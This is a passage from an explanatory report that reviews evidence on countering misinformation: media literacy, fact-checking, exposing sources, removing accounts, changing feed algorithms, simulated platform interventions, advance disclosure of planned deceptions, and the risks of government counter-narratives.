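Other trials differ on whether teaching people to spot falsehoods must also make them doubt true information. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* found that advice on judging cancer news made Americans doubt accurate reports as well as inaccurate ones. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, a July 2026 experiment, found that people could learn about common tactics without becoming more cynical. Its participants rated 13 false claims and seven true ones, which is a fairly hard test because seeing mostly false claims can itself make people more sceptical.

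People may need more help believing true news than doubting false news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. People generally rated true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12), but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32). A response that makes people doubt everything would therefore worsen the larger error, disbelieving true news. For the water rumour, a city might gain as much by making genuine test results easy to find and trust as by warning residents about fake ones.

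### Where the evidence is thin

Bateman and Jackson (2024) reviewed ten measures in *Countering Disinformation Effectively*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They rated how much researchers knew about each measure, how well it seemed to work and how easily it could be scaled up. The table shows seven of the ten.

| Measure | How much is known | How well it seems to work | How easily it grows |
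|---|---|---|---|
| Media literacy lessons | Significant | Significant | Difficult |
| Fact-checking | Significant | Modest | Modest |
| Labels on posts | Modest | Modest | Easy |
| Counter-messaging | Modest | Modest | Difficult |
| Statecraft (such as sanctions and cyber operations) | Modest | Limited | Modest |
| Removing networks of fake accounts | Limited | Modest | Modest |
| Changing recommendation algorithms | Limited | Significant | Modest |

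None of the ten measures was at once well studied, very effective and easy to expand. The ratings in the last two rows are based on limited research, so the "significant" rating for algorithms is more a judgement of potential than a measured result.

An earlier review, *Review of social science research on the impact of countermeasures*, found 223 studies published since 1972. All tested responses aimed at readers, and none tested removing accounts, although platforms relied on removals. Only four directly measured how a response affected people's use of real social media.

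Researchers have since collected field evidence on Facebook's fact-checks, Community Notes, videos about manipulation techniques and the order of posts in feeds. They still have very little on removing networks, and almost none on exposing a common source, announcing an adversary's plan or running a counter-narrative.

### Telling people where claims come from

Exposing a source should work by changing how people count evidence. In the earlier odds calculation, learning that one person had invented all the claims had as much effect as four fact-checks. A single exposure could also weaken claims that the same person publishes later.

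The experiment that comes closest to testing this explained the origin of one falsehood. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, told 365 Americans about the warehouse fire in a series of tweets. Some participants read only that the report of paint and gas cylinders was false. Others also read that it had been an honest mistake, or that it had been a lie. People in each corrected group mentioned the paint and cylinders about a third as often as people who read no correction. Adding either explanation made no detectable difference. About a quarter of the people in each corrected group remembered the correction but still used the falsehood at least once.

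Connor Desai and Reimers found the same pattern with 158 other people, some of whom read about a van crash supposedly caused by a drunk driver. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The researchers suggest that explaining the lie might have made people more certain the claim was false but also more suspicious of the person correcting it.

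These results don't count against exposing a campaign. In the odds calculation, once someone fully accepts a correction, the corrected claim carries no weight, so explaining where it came from should add little. The benefit should appear in how people judge other claims from the same source, and the experiment included no such claims. It also tested explanations involving a single person's lie or mistake, which is quite different from showing that dozens of apparently separate posts came from one campaign.

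In the field, the effect of exposing a source is hard to make permanent. The warning about DC Weekly, for example, did not automatically carry over to the sites that replaced it. Exposure can also lead people to reject something true. If a dishonest campaign circulates an accurate report about the pumping station, people who learn that the campaign is dishonest may disbelieve the report.

### Removing accounts and demoting posts

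Removing a network stops it from posting under its current names and makes its operators rebuild their audience. AI makes new text easy to produce, but an account with 100,000 real followers is still hard to replace. Bateman and Jackson found only fragmentary evidence that removal works, including unverified company statements, draft studies by platforms and US intelligence. It suggests that continuous removals might reduce a network's influence and make it somewhat harder to run, but few platforms claim to have achieved this. The benefit also depends on whether the network was influencing anyone. A handful of studies suggest that these networks may not spread falsehoods very effectively, so removing thousands of accounts may change little.

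Demotion leaves a post online but reduces how many people see it. The French study of Facebook could not separate the effect of demotion from that of labels. Bateman and Jackson warn that changing an algorithm to suppress falsehoods would also suppress some legitimate posts.

Field experiments on feeds test what happens when a platform stops choosing posts for people. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues assigned X users to either a feed chosen by the platform or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the platform's feed used X more and moved towards more conservative opinions. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the activists the platform's feed had shown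 them. Changing a feed may therefore be more useful before people follow many misleading accounts than afterwards.

### Simulating several measures at once

A platform could use all these measures together, but outsiders can't test this on millions of users. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) simulated it in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, using 10.5 million Twitter posts from the 2020 US election. Their data covered 454 bursts of activity, each about a misleading story.

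Their model borrows from research on epidemics. It divides each burst into five-minute steps and gives the topic a virality score. The score rises with the logarithm of the number of followers of everyone who has just posted, and it decays as people lose interest. It then predicts the next step:

expected posts = exp(a + b × virality)

Here, a is the background level of discussion and b is the strength of virality's effect. More posts raise the score, which leads to more posts, so a small early cut in posts can grow into a large one.

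| Simulated measure | Median fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove all matching posts after 30 minutes | 94% |
| Remove all matching posts after four hours | 56% |
| Cut virality by 10% after four hours | 45% |
| Prompts that cut sharing by 10% | 26% |
| Prompts that cut sharing by 20% | 40% |
| Ban verified accounts after three misleading incidents | 13% |
| Modest combination | 53% |
| Stronger combination | 63% |

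The first three results assume that the platform acts on every misleading story, and they are much smaller if it acts on only a fifth of them. The modest combination is more realistic. In it, the platform slows 5% of stories after two hours and removes a fifth of those after four hours. Prompts cut sharing by 10%, accounts that Twitter had already banned stay off, and verified or very large accounts lose access after spreading three misleading stories.

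The 10% cut in virality is larger than it sounds because the virality score is logarithmic. If accounts with a combined million followers post in the first five minutes, cutting the score by 10% is equivalent to reducing that audience to about 250,000. To achieve this, a platform might have to hide the topic from most potential viewers.

The model also assumes that the people spreading the stories don't react. A real campaign could reword its posts to avoid removal or open new accounts, and AI makes both easier. Bak-Coleman and colleagues modelled posts rather than beliefs, and they counted every post that matched their search terms, probably including some that argued against the stories.

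The biggest gap for narratives is that the researchers left out stories about Dominion, the company whose voting machines featured in prominent claims of election fraud. Discussion of those stories stayed heavy for long periods, which the model was not designed to handle. The simulation therefore covers short bursts about single stories better than the sustained narrative that connected them. The size of a story's largest burst strongly predicted how much people posted about it later. This is a reason to act early, although a popular subject would probably produce both a large burst and a long discussion without one causing the other.

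Another simulation, in *Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks*, modelled a hashtag that linked 5G phone networks to the coronavirus. Fact-checking worked well early in the hashtag's spread, while deleting tweets was moderately effective and depended less on timing. Here too, speed helped, and an early response that combined strong fact-checking with some deletion worked best.

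Pisani and colleagues criticise the model by Bak-Coleman and colleagues because it ignores who follows whom and how the platform chooses which posts to show. Their own model separates what people see from whether they retweet it, using posts by Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. They used it to compare technique videos, accuracy prompts and a chronological feed.

The videos reduced sharing by an average of 1.6 retweets per user a month, the prompts by 0.3 and the chronological feed by 1.5. Only the feed made the debate less divided into separate audiences. It did so in every simulation when all users received it, and in 86% of simulations when a randomly chosen 10% did. A less divided audience might make it easier for corrections to reach believers, but the simulation did not test this.

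The comparison is partly uneven, because the videos and prompts affected only posts from untrustworthy sources while the feed affected all posts. The researchers also assumed that the effect of a video on YouTube would carry over to Twitter and last a full month, which is generous because inoculation can fade quickly. Their model takes the number of posts from each source as given, so it can't show what would happen if a campaign used AI to publish ten times as much.

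### Announcing a deception in advance

A government that discovers a planned deception can describe it before it happens. In early February 2022, US officials said that Russia was preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, with actors playing mourners, as a pretext for invading Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February.

An announcement like this can take away a video's value as evidence. Suppose a viewer thinks a convincing video is four times as likely to appear after a real Ukrainian attack as without one. Seeing the video would multiply her odds that Ukraine attacked by four. If she has been told to expect a fake, she might think the video almost equally likely either way, and it would hardly change her mind. One announcement could cover many versions of the video, because it describes the false accusation they would all support.

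Bateman and Jackson suggest that leaders' efforts to inform the public in advance may be the most effective tool of statecraft, although they think statecraft as a whole has limited effects. The Ukrainian case can't show how effective such efforts are, because nobody can observe the same weeks without the announcement, and people also learned a great deal about Russia's intentions from the invasion itself. The announcement did not prevent the war. The experiment on AI-written warnings about election rumours gives better evidence that a specific warning can work, although its designers knew what people would read next.

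An announcement also looks mistaken if the adversary abandons the plan because it has become public. Officials often can't publish their evidence without revealing how they obtained it, so people have to take their word. This is a weak position when the narrative is that the government lies. Advance disclosure also depends on discovering the plan, which is less likely when thousands of unconnected people are using AI to earn money from a rumour.

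### Offering a competing true account

PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports that alternative explanations seemed to make messages against conspiracy theories more persuasive, which agrees with the earlier experiments on supplying a true cause. Bateman and Jackson find strong evidence that truthful campaigns that engage people's feelings and ideas work better than facts alone.

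That finding seems to conflict with the experiments by Ecker and colleagues, in which corrections told as stories worked no better than plain ones. But the campaigns change much more than the format. They choose a speaker the audience trusts and a theme that matters to it, and they try to show respect and give people something to do. Any of these could account for the difference. These features also make campaigns costly and their success hard to measure, which is why Bateman and Jackson rate what is known about them as only modest.

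Nobody can give a true account early unless someone already knows it, and investigators did not in the days after the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life. A wrong account can do more harm than a late one. If the water company blamed influenza for the busy hospital on the first day and doctors later found a stomach infection, residents would have a real error to add to the rumour. It would be safer for the company to give the known facts early, such as the pumping station's repair dates, and say when the test results will be ready.

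### Who decides which account is true

The main objection to counter-narratives is that they can become propaganda. Bateman and Jackson accept that campaigns using stories and emotional appeals can be hard to distinguish from political advocacy, and that any institution with the power to declare what is true is claiming authority. They consider removing fake accounts more neutral. The danger is greater where governments also control the law. *Countering Misinformation* notes that authoritarian states have passed laws against "false" information. A government could call criticism of itself a false narrative and present its own version as the correction.

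One reply is that governments can be open about being the source of a counter-narrative. Bruns and colleagues found that naming the European Commission made no significant difference, on average, to how well warnings and corrections worked, so governments have little to gain from hiding their role. Among people with little trust in the EU, however, a correction that named the Commission reduced the article's credibility less than an anonymous one did. This result is less certain because the researchers measured trust after the experiment. They recommend working with people whom distrustful groups do trust, such as doctors and nurses, which would be better than hiding the sponsor.

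An account can also rely on facts that outsiders can check. "The station closed for repairs from 4 to 9 March, and these are the test results" is easier to verify than "the company has always put residents first". An independent laboratory or inspector would be a better author than the company, because a company's denial proves little.

Neither safeguard is complete. A government can mislead people with accurate facts as easily as anyone else. Residents are better protected if journalists and critics can publish a rival account and challenge the official one. A government that offers a counter-narrative but uses its powers to remove competing accounts takes that protection away, even if its account is true.
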